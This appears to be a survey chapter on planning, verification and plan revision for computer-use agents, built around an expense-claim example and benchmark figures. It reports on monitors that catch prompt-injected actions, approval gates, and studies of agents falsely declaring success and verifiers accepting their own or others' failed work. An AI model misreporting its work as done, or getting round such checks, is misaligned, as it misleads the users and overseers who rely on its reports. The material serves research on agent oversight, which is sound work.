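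Critics' mistakes often come from a lack of information about the application. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) examines 63 wrong verdicts by a critic that scores agents' steps. In 26, the critic lacked information about the right menu, setting or syntax. For instance, it treated the password manager as the right place when the task called for the cookie settings. It misread the screen or the effect of an action in 14 cases, overlooked a condition in the request in 12, and overrated the value of a sub-goal in 11. An application map could supply some of the missing information, but it would not help with errors such as a misread date.

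### Detection rates and false alarms

An accuracy figure combines two errors with different consequences: letting a bad action through and stopping a good one. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) lets us separate them. People labelled 2,264 proposed actions by whether they served the user's request without causing unauthorised harm, and 1,000 of the actions failed that test. More than half of those 1,000 followed malicious instructions planted on the screen, an attack known as prompt injection.

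DeAction, the system from this study, approves obviously sound actions after a quick check and analyses the rest in detail. With GPT-5.1 Thinking, it caught 76.8% of the bad actions, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. That implies about 86 false alarms on 1,264 sound actions, or 6.8%. An earlier method, Task Shield, caught 88.8% of the bad actions with GPT-5.1 Instant, but by the same calculation it also flagged about two thirds of the sound ones.

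Even a rate of 6.8% is troublesome in ordinary use, where bad actions are much rarer than in this test. If a share $b$ of actions is bad, the critic catches a share $d$ of them and it flags a share $f$ of the sound ones, then the share of alarms that are justified is

$$\frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}.$$

If 2% of an agent's actions are bad, and DeAction catches 76.8% of those but also flags 6.8% of the good ones, only 19% of the actions it flags are bad. In a 493-step run like the recorded expense claim, it would catch about eight of the ten bad actions and raise 33 false alarms.

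An agent can still finish its task after a false alarm, because DeAction explains why it flagged the action and the agent proposes another. In live tests with GPT-5.1 Instant, DeAction flagged 16% of steps, and the agents revised 78% of those into actions that DeAction accepted. Checking took 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds per step. Success on ordinary OSWorld tasks rose from 26.0% to 30.7% for one agent, hardly changed for another, and fell from 42.9% to 40.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. DeAction is far more useful where attacks are likely, since it cut the share of attacks that succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 60% to 6%.

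Some critics score higher, but the figures are hard to compare. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), a critic judges whether a step is feasible on the current screen and makes progress. It agreed with human experts on about 89% of 200 sampled steps, but high agreement is easier to reach if most of the sampled steps are sound. All these verdicts also become outdated quickly, and a slow critic gives the screen more time to change before the agent acts. *NaturalGAIA* describes pop-ups that appear while the model is still thinking, so that a correct action lands on a screen that has changed.

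### Sub-goals that cannot be achieved

A program can sometimes use a domain model to prove that a sub-goal is impossible. For example, suppose the expense model no longer includes `attach-receipts`. Starting again with no facts, the program adds the effects of every action that can run, ignores all deletions, and repeats until nothing new appears. It obtains `draft`, then `lines-complete`, and then stops. Since `submitted` never appears even when deletions are ignored, no order of actions can reach it. As before, the proof holds only for the model, and the real portal might also accept receipts by e-mail.

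*Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026) builds test tasks on the same principle. It runs several agents on a task with a fixed set of functions, keeps the successful runs, and finds the functions that all of them used. Removing those functions should make the task impossible, which a good agent should recognise. The method could mislabel some tasks as impossible, because a removed function may have a substitute that no agent tried.

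Agents sometimes keep repeating an action that doesn't work. In a run that Aghzal and colleagues recorded, GPT-5 nano had to choose a park from a menu on an amusement company's site. It tried the same selection three times and failed each time. Repeating one action more than three times accounted for 10.4% of all its failures.

Many agents must produce an action at every step, so they cannot report that no action will work. Aghzal and colleagues recommend letting agents report this, as ScopeAct's worker already can by answering BREAK. The planner's next step should depend on the obstacle. If the bank site is down, the planner can work on another sub-goal that is ready and return later. If a function is missing, it can look for a way to do the same thing on screen. If the hotel never issued a receipt, only the user can decide what to claim.

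### Approval for actions that cannot be undone

An action is reversible in a domain model if later actions can restore the facts it changed. A `withdraw-report` action that removed `submitted` and restored `draft` would make submission reversible in the model. The approver would still have received an e-mail, but the model would not include that unless somebody had added it. Payments, deletions and sent messages raise the same problem, and mistakes with them are serious enough that the ask-or-act rule justifies asking the user even when the agent is fairly sure.

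The agent can build the user's consent into the plan by adding `(approved ?r)` to the preconditions of `submit-report`. Only a reply from the user should add this fact, and every action that edits the report should delete it, so that consent to one version doesn't carry over to another. The program that executes the agent's actions must also enforce this requirement, because a worker clicking through the portal can press "Submit" even when the plan doesn't allow it.

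Current products use simpler rules. GitHub (2026) released computer use for its Copilot assistant as a public preview in October and demonstrated it working through an expense report in Safari. Copilot asks for approval before it controls an application, and the user can choose to always allow certain applications. This rule is easy to understand but coarse, because the bank site and the expense portal may both be open in Safari, and permission to control the browser covers both reading a charge and submitting a claim. Gemini on Android pauses before checkout, which is closer to the step that can't be undone.

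Approving everything would be safer only if the user kept reading the requests. At ten seconds each, approving all 493 steps of the expense run would take 82 minutes. If DeAction sent its alarms to the user instead of the agent, a 16% rate would mean 79 interruptions. Attention matters as much as time. Suppose a sub-goal is wrong with probability $e$, the user notices with probability $v$, an unnoticed error costs $L$ and a request costs $c$. Asking for approval pays only if

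$$e\,v\,L > c.$$

If an action has a 5% chance of error, an error loses 60 minutes, and each approval request takes one minute, an attentive user who notices 80% of errors saves an average of 2.4 minutes per request. A user who has grown used to pressing "Allow" and notices only 20% saves 0.6 minutes, less than the minute the request takes. For the expense claim, one request just before submission, with the amounts and receipts side by side, is likely to protect the researcher better than ten requests along the way.

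## Checking that a sub-goal has been achieved

After the researcher approves the claim, the agent clicks "Submit". The submission can fail even if the agent clicks the right button, for example because the portal rejects an empty field or drops an attachment. The sub-goal is achieved only when the portal shows one submitted report with the right amounts and all three attachments. A domain model records `submitted` as soon as the action runs, so a verifier has to check the portal to find out whether that record is correct.

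The grading instructions in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* let an agent skip a confirming step, such as checking that a file is gone, if the final state is correct. The grader can see that state because it judges the run afterwards, but an agent in the middle of a task has to check whether a sub-goal has been achieved.

### Where to look for evidence

| Evidence | What it can show about the claim | What it can miss |
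|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The portal's confirmation message | Anything off the screen, or a page that hasn't refreshed |
| Accessibility data | The exact text of the status and amount fields | The content of images, and elements without labels |
| File contents | Whether an attachment contains every receipt image | Whether the portal received that file |
| Application records | The amount, status and attachments that the portal has stored | Whether the stored amount matches the receipt |
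| Command output | Whether an upload script ended without an error | Whether the script uploaded the right file |

The best check is usually to look where the application stores the result. The benchmark by Yu and colleagues compares spreadsheets cell by cell and reads the shopping cart from the accessibility tree. Visiting a web page leaves little to inspect afterwards, so they changed "reach this page" tasks to "bookmark this page" and read the browser's bookmark file. A planner can also write sub-goals that leave a result to inspect. For example, "Save the Menlo Park receipt as a file" is easier to check than "look at the Menlo Park receipt".

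*D-GARA* (2025), a test of how agents cope with unexpected events, runs a program after every action that compares the structure of the interface with a stated goal. If the agent reports that it is done but the goal hasn't been met, the run counts as a failure. These checks are exact, but someone has to write one for each task.

Agents are less likely to catch a plausible wrong value than an error message. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an experiment with faulty tools in which agents reported the problem 91% of the time when a tool returned an explicit error, but only 59% of the time when it returned a believable wrong number. The $1,846.00 that the agent might misread from the hotel receipt is also a believable wrong number.

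Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, measured how much it helps to look beyond the screen. Their verifier, VAGEN, is itself an agent. It starts with the last screenshot and a summary of the worker's actions, which leaves out the worker's plans and intentions because these may be mistaken. If that isn't enough, it fetches earlier screenshots. As a last resort it runs commands or opens applications on the machine. People judged Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at 361 OSWorld tasks, and the same model then acted as verifier with different evidence:

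| Evidence available | Agreement with people | Failed runs accepted | Successful runs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last screenshot | 73.8% | about 24% | 27% |
| Last 15 screenshots | 83.7% | about 25% | 12% |
| Any screenshot, plus the machine itself | 92.9% | about 11% | 5% |

The third column is calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy. More screenshots helped the verifier recognise successes, but only access to the machine reduced false acceptances. The benchmark's own scripts were also too strict. They passed 55.9% of the runs, while people passed about 65%, as inferred from the figures.

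This kind of checking is slow. VAGEN took an average of 17.4 steps to check a task that had taken the worker 28.5, so checking every small sub-goal this way would hardly be practical. A verifier that can click can also do damage. For repeated checks, Cui and colleagues limited the verifier to actions that don't change the evidence. In the expense portal, it should likewise be able to open the report but not edit it.

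### VLAA-GUI

Agents often declare success too early, which was the most common cause of failed criteria on MyPCBench. *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search* (Han, Tu and colleagues, 2026) presents VLAA-GUI, an agent designed to prevent this. A single model, the Manager, both plans and acts, and it doesn't divide the task into sub-goals in advance. It keeps a list of conditions that must be true at the end and chooses its actions based on which of these are not yet true.

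At the first step, the Manager writes one to three success criteria that it can confirm on the screen. It marks any that require an exact value, such as an amount of $2,353.99, and must later find that value in readable form. If a result isn't visible, it has to choose a visible sign of it, such as a file name in a folder. Han and colleagues acknowledge that these signs may be inadequate.

At every step, the Manager updates each criterion on the list from the evidence. It also checks its last action, and the check depends on the type of action. After it changes a setting, the label should be different, and after it saves a file, the file or a confirmation message should appear. If nothing has changed, it waits and looks again, because the screen can be slow to update.

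Once every criterion appears to hold and the screen has settled, the Manager declares the task done. A separate model call, the judge, then checks that claim against the original instruction, the current screenshot and the recent history. Because the judge has the original instruction, it can detect a requirement missing from the Manager's list. It is prompted to reject when in doubt. If it accepts but also lists missing steps or uses a phrase such as "not sure", a program changes the verdict to a rejection. The reasons for a rejection go into the Manager's history, and the run continues.

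One OSWorld task is to make the slide numbers in a presentation red. The Manager changed one master slide, the template that sets the layout for other slides, and declared the task done. The judge rejected this because the number was still grey and the file unsaved. The Manager then used a search tool to look up instructions, which explained that a presentation can have several master slides, and it found a second one. It changed the colour on both and declared the task done again. The judge rejected this too because the file was still unsaved, and accepted the result only after the Manager saved it.

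A rejected agent may just repeat what it did before, so VLAA-GUI also has a detector of repeated actions, which runs after every step:

- If the same action on the same target has twice changed nothing visible, the Manager must act in another way, for instance with a keyboard shortcut instead of a click.
- If the same screen has appeared three times without progress, the Manager must change its approach, for instance by editing the file with a program instead of using menus.
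- A model also reviews the recent history for longer unproductive patterns. When it calls for a switch, the system bans the repeated action at the next step.

VLAA-GUI completed 77.5% of the OSWorld tasks with Claude Opus 4.6 and up to 100 steps, above the human reference of 72.4%. Much of that score comes from the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 71.7% in the full system and 69.2% with the same tools but without the completion checks, the detector or search. Anthropic reports 72.1% for Sonnet 4.6 with its own computer-use tools, so a better interface may raise the score as much as all three additions combined.

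Han and colleagues also removed each part in turn. WindowsAgentArena is a benchmark of 154 tasks on Windows.

| Benchmark, model and step limit | Full system | No completion checks | No repetition detector | No search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Sonnet 4.6, 50 | 71.1% | 68.5% | 69.7% | 68.9% |
| OSWorld, Sonnet 4.6, 100 | 71.7% | 68.8% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash, 50 | 63.1% | 66.0% | 58.9% | 62.5% |
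| OSWorld, Gemini 3 Flash, 100 | 68.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% | 65.8% |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash, 50 | 60.4% | 51.3% | 52.6% | 49.4% |
| WindowsAgentArena, Gemini 3 Flash, 100 | 61.0% | 51.3% | 55.8% | 53.9% |

The completion checks helped in five of the six settings. The exception was Gemini 3 Flash with 50 steps on OSWorld, where the checks reduced false declarations of success from 97 to 72 but the agent completed about ten fewer tasks. Checking used steps that Flash needed for the tasks themselves. With a limit of 15 steps, the checks lowered its score by 11.3 points. The much larger gains on Windows came mainly from office applications, where success at 50 steps was 32.6% with the checks and 11.6% without.

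Even so, most failures ended in a false declaration. With 100 steps, this happened in 91.9% of Sonnet 4.6's failed tasks with the checks and 95.5% without them. On a subset of 60 tasks, adding the checks to the basic agent with Gemini 3 Flash also raised the average number of actions from 16.8 to 27.3 and the number of model calls from 28 to at least 89.

### How often verifiers are wrong

The verifier in *ANCHOR* (2026), which filters training data for agents, matched human judgments on 87 of 100 runs, but that figure doesn't show whether the verifier more often accepts failed runs or rejects successful ones.

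Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, report both errors for web tasks. Each cell below gives the result for 140 runs that the team's own experts labelled, then for 106 that outside annotators labelled. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Verifier and its model | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | Kappa |
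|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge, GPT-4o | 45%, 60% | 24%, 12% | 0.31, 0.13 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22%, 40% | 33%, 12% | 0.44, 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7%, 26% | 57%, 29% | 0.33, 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1%, 8% | 32%, 31% | 0.64, 0.58 |

The Universal Verifier, the team's own system, writes its criteria from the request alone, then picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, so it is less likely to overlook an important one from the middle of a long run. It almost never accepts a failure, as the paper's abstract emphasises, but it also rejects almost a third of the successes, which the abstract leaves out. Giving WebJudge the newer model made it stricter but not much better.

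Human judgments are also imperfect. The outside annotators agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.53 to 0.57, about the same as their agreement with the Universal Verifier. After reading the verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always because they had missed a failure described there.

By default, language models that check an agent's work tend to accept it. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call this agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. They tested 14 model configurations on about 1,300 web and desktop runs and compared the verdicts with those of the benchmarks' scripts, after correcting faults in some of the scripts. GPT-5 accepted 22% of the failed runs, and Gemini 2.5 Lite accepted 66%. The models often wrote justifications for flawed runs. Asking a model several times and taking the majority verdict hardly helped.

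One way to make a verifier accept fewer failed runs is to have the model describe success before it sees the run. The model writes this description from only the request and the opening screenshot, then uses it to judge the run. With this method, GPT-5 accepted 13% of failed runs, while the share of successful runs it rejected rose only from 14% to 15%. The method also helped in live use. On the web benchmark VisualWebArena, an agent completed 45% of tasks alone, 46% with advice from an ordinary verifier and 54% with advice from the two-step version.

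### When the verifier shares the worker's mistakes

VLAA-GUI's judge uses the same model as its Manager, so it may misread the same screen in the same way. The clearest evidence for this risk comes from outside computer use. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged wrong answers to questions about medical images without knowing which model had written each answer. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even after the analysis accounted for each model's general leniency.

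Using a different model to check the agent's work is only a partial solution. Andrade and colleagues' agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and UI-TARS-1.5, and verifiers from the GPT and Qwen families still marked too many of their failures as successes.

The evidence a verifier uses matters as much as the model it runs on. Suppose the worker has misread the Menlo Park receipt and recorded $1,846.00 in its notes. A verifier that compares the portal with those notes will pass the report, whichever model it uses. The same model might find the error if it opened the receipt and reported the total without seeing the worker's figure. *VeriHarness* (2026) similarly argues that a model can usefully check its own work because the verifier has a separate context and a narrower task, and can look up evidence that the first attempt missed.

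Repeating a check also helps less when the checks share mistakes. Two checks that each catch half of all errors will together catch 75% if they err independently, but only 50% if they miss the same errors. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) notes that earlier work on training with unreliable verifiers assumed independence, although panels of language-model judges make correlated errors.

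### What a check buys

Let $p$ be the chance that the worker achieves a sub-goal at the first attempt and $d$ the chance that the verifier detects a failure. If the verifier never rejects a good result, and the worker gets one clean retry, the sub-goal succeeds with probability

$$p + (1-p)\,d\,p.$$

For the 20 sub-goals from the earlier compounding example, with $p = 0.97$, this gives:

| Detection rate $d$ | Success per sub-goal | Success on the whole task |
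|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.0% | 54% |
| 0.4 | 98.2% | 69% |
| 0.8 | 99.3% | 87% |

Agents that check their own work can still miss many errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents on 89 command-line tasks. They replayed each run up to the first complete solution, tested whether it was correct, and compared the result with the agent's own check. The agents almost always checked their work, but detected only 61.4% of the wrong solutions and repaired 49.4% of those they detected. About 10% of correct solutions failed the agents' checks.

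These rates are somewhat uncertain because language models labelled what each check had concluded. Such labelling is difficult even for people. In *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026), two annotators judged whether agents had verified their work, and their agreement was low (kappa = 0.29).

To use these rates, let $r$ be the chance that the worker repairs a detected failure, $f$ the chance that the verifier rejects a good result, and $g$ the chance that a good result survives the unnecessary retry. The success rate per sub-goal becomes

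$$p\,[1 - f(1-g)] + (1-p)\,d\,r.$$

With $d = 0.614$ and $r = 0.494$ but no false rejections, the whole task succeeds 66% of the time. If the verifier also rejects 10% of good results and 97% of those are still good after the retry, the success rate drops to 62%. If only 90% are still good, it drops to 54%, the same as with no check.

As with the critics' false alarms, good results are so common that only about one in six rejections would be justified. The agent should therefore check again, preferably using different evidence, before it redoes anything. This matters most after submission, when an unnecessary retry could file the claim twice.

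Models also differ greatly in how well they repair errors. GPT-5.5 detected 49.6% of its wrong solutions and repaired 75.5% of those, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B detected 69.8% and repaired 23.7%. Stronger models probably miss more of their mistakes because those mistakes are subtler. A better verifier is of limited use if the worker can't fix the errors found. Across the ten agents, repair rate and final accuracy had a correlation of 0.98.

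### Why the whole task needs its own check

In the tests by Yu and colleagues, the system reported success on 111 of the 125 tasks it failed. Some of these failures came from mistakes by individual workers, but a task can also fail even when every sub-goal has passed its check.

The plan may lack a necessary sub-goal, as when no worker was assigned to compare the shops' prices. A later sub-goal may undo an earlier one, for instance if the agent replaces an attachment after the verifier has inspected it. The situation may also change, as when a corrected receipt arrives by e-mail after the agent has matched the original to a bank charge. A mistake can also carry over from one sub-goal to the next. If the agent misreads the request and collects receipts for the wrong trip, the receipts will still match the charges and the lines will still match the receipts, so every check will pass.

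A final check should therefore start from the original request, not the plan. It also helps to write the criteria before the work begins. Rosset and colleagues found that a model that wrote and scored criteria in one step tailored them to what the agent had done. Models also added requirements the user had never stated, so the criteria need checking against the request.

No list covers everything an agent might do wrong, so the Universal Verifier checks separately for unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. For the expense claim, this means confirming that the earlier report and the bank balance haven't changed.

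The final check of the claim needs two parts because submission is hard to undo. Before asking for approval, the verifier should open the saved draft, compare each line with the receipt and the bank charge, and open all three attachments. After the agent clicks "Submit", the verifier should reload the portal's list of reports and confirm that it contains exactly one new report for the trip, with the status "submitted".

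## Revising the rest of the plan after each sub-goal

The planner has to change what comes next when a verifier rejects a result, and sometimes after a success as well. Suppose the agent has matched the receipts to the bank charges and is filling in the expense lines when the Menlo Park hotel e-mails a corrected receipt, with a total of $2,203.99 instead of $2,353.99. Every sub-goal so far has passed its check and nothing on the screen looks wrong, but the claim will be wrong unless the planner receives this information and changes the remaining sub-goals.

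### When to reconsider

A planner can keep its original plan throughout, revise it only after a failure, or reconsider it after every sub-goal. *Agent S2* (Agashe, Wong and colleagues, 2025) describes a desktop agent that reconsiders its plan after every sub-goal. When a worker reports SUCCESS or FAILURE, the planner receives the user's instruction, the previous list of sub-goals and the current screenshot, and writes a new list of everything still to do. The first entry becomes the worker's next sub-goal. In one run, the user wanted to turn off "Dim screen when inactive", but the settings had no option with exactly that name. The planner revised its list, and the agent found the right option.

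The three policies would handle the corrected receipt differently:

| Policy | What happens after the e-mail arrives |
|---|---|
| Plan fixed at the start | The agent enters $2,353.99, attaches the old receipt and submits |
| Revised only after a failure | The same, because the portal, the old receipt and the old bank charge still agree, so no check fails |
| Reconsidered after every sub-goal | The planner can add sub-goals to fetch the new receipt and correct the line, if it knows about the e-mail |

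The condition in the last row is easy to overlook. Agent S2's planner is given the current screen, which at this point shows the portal, not the inbox. Unless a notification happens to be visible, the planner will produce the same list of sub-goals again. The plan therefore needs a sub-goal to check for new mail, ideally just before submission.

The evidence for revising the plan after every sub-goal was thin at first. On 65 OSWorld tasks, Agent S2's success rate was higher when it revised after every sub-goal than when it revised only after failures, by 4.6 percentage points (three tasks) with a limit of 15 steps and by 6.2 points (four tasks) with a limit of 50. The models date from early 2025, when the whole system scored 34.5% on OSWorld, so the result is now mainly of historical interest.

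### Updating the plan after every action

Some planners reconsider even more often. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mobile-Agent-v3*, describe an agent for phones and desktops that updates its plan after each action. In the notation used earlier, the update is

$$(U_t, D_t) = M(l,\, o_t,\, U_{t-1},\, D_{t-1},\, a_t,\, f_t,\, N_t).$$

The planner $M$ produces two lists, the pending sub-goals $U_t$ and the completed ones $D_t$. It works from the instruction $l$, the previous versions of both lists, the screenshot $o_t$ taken before the latest action $a_t$, and that action with the worker's reason for it. It also receives feedback $f_t$ and the saved notes $N_t$.

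The feedback comes from a separate model call that compares the screens before and after the action. The call returns a verdict, SUCCESS or FAILURE, and an explanation, such as that clicking "Submit" did not open the next page and the message "Invalid credentials" appeared. After a success, the planner moves any finished sub-goal to the completed list and reorders the rest. After a failure, it can reorder the sub-goals, rewrite one, add a corrective one or return to an earlier strategy.

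As written, the rule gives the planner the old screenshot, so the feedback is its only information about what the latest action changed. If a notification about the hotel's e-mail appeared after a successful click, the feedback might leave it out, since the comparison is about the click's intended effect. The planner could still pick up the notification at the next update if it was still on screen. The system scored 37.7% on OSWorld and 73.3% on AndroidWorld, but those scores reflect all its parts together.

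### Changing a task graph during the run

MACU, a system by Koh and colleagues, edits a whole task graph while several workers are busy. It shows in some detail what a planner needs for such edits.

The planner writes the first graph from the request and a screenshot of the starting screen, and a program checks that the graph is valid. Under its instructions, the planner should prefer a few large sub-goals and not add work the user didn't request. For a request to find a cheap hotel in New York, it should send one worker to one booking site, because the user didn't ask it to compare four sites. The planner always handles the last node itself, combining the results into a reply.

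Up to four workers then run at once, each on its own virtual machine, a simulated computer with separate files and windows. MACU's planner reviews the graph as soon as one worker finishes, whereas Yu and colleagues' planner waits for a whole round of workers to return. MACU's planner also reviews the graph when there is room for another worker, and it may check on a running worker partway through.

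At each of these points the planner can leave the graph alone or make one or more of the following edits:

- add a sub-goal;
- remove one that hasn't started;
- rewrite the instruction or prerequisites of one that hasn't started;
- cancel one that is running.

The planner can't alter completed sub-goals or create a cycle in the plan. To retry failed work, it adds a new sub-goal. The new worker can start from a copy of the machine as it was before the failed attempt or as the failed worker left it. The second option saves time if, for example, the first worker logged in and filled out half a form before it ran out of time.

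Workers run on separate machines, which makes it harder to pass files between them. After each sub-goal, a program lists the files that the worker created or changed, and the planner chooses which to keep in a shared store. The planner can then attach a stored file to a later sub-goal, and the system copies the file to the same location on the new worker's machine. The planner can't name these files in the first graph because they don't exist yet.

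Before it releases a worker, the planner can also read the worker's last replies and screenshots, then either send a changed instruction for the worker to continue with or request a summary. This takes less effort than adding a sub-goal when the work is nearly done.

Finally, the planner has an edit budget, which normally allows it to change the graph ten times per task. Decisions to change nothing don't count toward the budget. Once the budget is used up, the graph stays as it is.

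One OSWorld run shows why such edits help. The user wanted a document in Times New Roman. The first worker selected the text and applied the font, but the word processor displayed a warning that the font was not installed and that another would be substituted. The planner then added a sub-goal with instructions to install the font, reopen the document, apply the font again and confirm that the warning was gone. With a fixed graph, the run would have ended with the substitute font.

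### What the edits achieved

Koh and colleagues compared MACU with a single agent on four benchmarks. Qwen3.6-27B carried out the tasks in both setups, and Claude Opus 4.6 was MACU's planner. Three of the benchmarks were Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, WebTailBench, which has 609 varied web tasks, and Odysseys, which has 200 long tasks based on real browsing.

| Benchmark | Success, single agent → MACU | Median minutes per task, single agent → MACU | Tasks in which the graph changed |
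|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 43.8% → 48.5% | 26.6 → 21.4 | 45.7% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 52.2% → 55.6% | 18.5 → 33.6 | 68.0% |
| WebTailBench | 20.8% → 29.5% | 39.0 → 55.2 | 73.5% |
| Odysseys | 8.5% → 34.0% | 162.4 → 110.3 | 74.5% |

Success rose on all four benchmarks, but tasks took longer on two of them. Most Online-Mind2Web tasks are a single chain of operations on one site, so extra workers have little to do and the planner's calls only add delay. The graphs for these tasks grew from an average of 2.1 sub-goals to 4.3 during the runs, mostly because the planner added retries. Odysseys tasks divide more naturally. Their first graphs had six sub-goals, and parallel work saved more time than planning added.

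Much of MACU's gain on the easier benchmarks comes from using a stronger planner. When Qwen3.6-27B was also the planner, MACU beat the single agent by only 1.1 points on OSWorld and 0.2 on Online-Mind2Web. On Odysseys it still scored 32.0%, so the gain there must come mainly from how MACU organises the work. But MACU completed only 9.2% of the hardest Odysseys tasks, compared with 1.8% for the single agent.

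On the easy Odysseys tasks, going from one worker to four cut the median time, excluding model response time, from 25.4 to 7.9 minutes. Success rose from 53.3% to 60.4%. Yu and colleagues saw no such rise when they added workers, but their planner couldn't try a second method while the first was still running.

To test the value of revision itself, Koh and colleagues varied the edit budget on 36 OSWorld tasks:

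| Edit budget | Success | Tasks completed | Planner's cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no planning | 25.0% | 9 | $0.00 |
| 1: a first graph that never changes | 27.8% | 10 | $0.08 |
| 5 | 47.2% | 17 | $0.41 |
| 10 | 58.3% | 21 | $0.46 |

Using a fixed graph gained one task, and allowing changes to the graph gained eleven more. This is the most direct evidence that revision matters more than the original plan, but it probably exaggerates the size of the effect. There were only 36 tasks, and the difference between a budget of 5 and a budget of 10 was four tasks. The worker was also a small, very weak model, Qwen3.5-4B, so the strong planner, Claude Opus 4.6, had many mistakes to correct. With the larger Qwen3.6-27B as worker, MACU raised success on the same tasks from 47.2% to 66.7%, but by only 4.7 points across all of OSWorld.

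Each retry also uses a unit of the budget, as does each edit in which the planner copies names, prices and dates into a later worker's instruction. An agent with a fixed graph therefore gets fewer attempts and passes on fewer facts, and either could account for part of the gap. To test the effect of extra attempts, Koh and colleagues let a single agent try each task up to eight times, stopping as soon as an attempt passed the benchmark's own script. MACU still did better for the same number of actions, up to about 200. Luck with retries is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of revised plans from that of better-informed workers.

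### Returning to an earlier state

If the agent has spent ten steps in the wrong part of the portal, rewriting the remaining sub-goals won't help until it goes back. *BEAP-Agent* (Lu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) treats the run as a depth-first search, which follows one path until it fails, then returns to the last point with an untried option and takes that instead.

After every action, a component called the tracker marks sub-goals as completed, adjusts the pending ones and decides whether to continue, go back, report failure or finish. To go back, the worker uses its history to choose actions that retrace its path, such as closing a dialog or returning to the previous page. The tracker checks the result, and the worker tries again if it hasn't gone back successfully. Once it has, the system records the failed path, and the planner writes a new plan that avoids that path but keeps the completed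 sub-goals. The agent can go back several steps because, as Lu and colleagues observed, the action just before the agent notices a problem is often not the one that caused it.

On OSWorld, with GPT-4o as planner and tracker and UI-TARS-1.5-7B as worker, the results were:

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full system | 28.2% |
| Without going back | 26.3% |
| Without the tracker, so with one plan that never changes | 23.6% |
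| The worker alone | 24.0% |

Going back added 1.9 points, or about seven tasks. As in Koh and colleagues' experiment, a plan that never changed made little difference, and here the worker did slightly better without it. The agent went back in 35.8% of tasks. It reached a usable state in 65.5% of its attempts, taking 2.72 steps on average. In Chrome it succeeded more than 80% of the time, perhaps because a browser has a back button and its pages look clearly different from one another. The agent can still fail the task after reaching a usable state.

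BEAP-Agent retraces its steps on the screen, while MACU can also copy a saved machine. Neither method can reverse everything in the expense claim:

| Change | How the agent can reverse it |
|---|---|
| Opening the wrong page | Go back or close the page |
| Saving a bad attachment on the desktop | Delete it, or return to a saved copy of the machine |
| Entering a wrong amount in the draft | Edit the draft |
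| Creating a second draft | Delete it in the portal, if the portal allows this |
| Submitting the report | Withdraw it, if possible, but the approver has already received an e-mail |
| Sending a message to the hotel | It can't, though it can send a correction |

A saved copy of the agent's machine doesn't include the company's server. If the agent creates a draft in the portal and then restores the copy, the draft will still be there, but the agent's files and windows will show no sign of it. The planner should keep a record of such outside changes that restoring the machine won't erase. Otherwise the agent may create the same draft again.

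### Repairing part of the plan

The hotel's e-mail doesn't affect the company rules, the employee number or the header of the new report, so the agent shouldn't have to redo any of that work. A task graph makes it possible to find what the e-mail does affect. The planner starts from the changed result and follows the arrows forward:

| Sub-goal | What the corrected receipt changes |
|---|---|
| Collect the receipts | Save the new Menlo Park receipt |
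| List the bank charges | Look for a refund of $150 |
| Match receipts to charges | Repeat for this stay |
| Prepare the attachments | Replace one receipt image |
| Fill in the expense lines | Correct one amount |
| Attach the files | Upload one file again |
| Submit | Obtain approval for the new total |

The second row doesn't follow from the arrows, because the list of bank charges never depended on the receipts. The planner has to infer that a corrected receipt may mean a refund, which is a good reason to let a model review the repair rather than leave it to a program that only follows arrows.

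Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *PLOVER*, describe a system built around this kind of repair. It splits the plan into completed steps $C_t$ and pending steps $U_t$, and every revision must leave the first part unchanged:

$$C_{t+1} = C_t.$$

The planner can change one pending step, a short sequence of steps or the whole remaining plan. Users see the proposed change next to the current plan and approve it before the agent continues. They can also start a revision by editing a step, typing an instruction or drawing on the screenshot to show which button they mean.

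The rule protects the record of what the agent did, but it doesn't guarantee that old results are still right. "Match receipts to charges" still counts as completed after the hotel's e-mail, although one of its results is now out of date. The planner has to add a new step to correct that result.

PLOVER also proposes repairs when the agent is stuck. It stops a step only when it detects both a repeated sequence of actions and a screen that hardly changes, because either alone can be harmless. An agent may have good reason to click "Next" five times, and a still screen may only mean that a page is loading. PLOVER marks the stopped step as failed and inserts a recovery step.

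Venkatesan and colleagues chose 38 OSWorld tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had previously failed and ran them without human help. The system failed or only partly succeeded on 26 of them. They repeated those 26 with a person who could intervene, and 23 improved, 17 to full success and 6 to partial success. The person stepped in 2.04 times per task on average, usually with a sentence or two or a mark on the screenshot. The 10 tasks that spanned several applications needed the most help, with an average of 2.40 interventions, and 6 of them ended in full success.

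The person was the paper's first author, who knew the system well, so Venkatesan and colleagues present the result as an upper limit. Some of the tasks might also have improved on a second run without help, since all 38 had failed before and 12 of them succeeded in the first unaided run. The study does show that many failed runs contain a lot of usable work, and that a short correction in the right place can save it.

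### What revision costs

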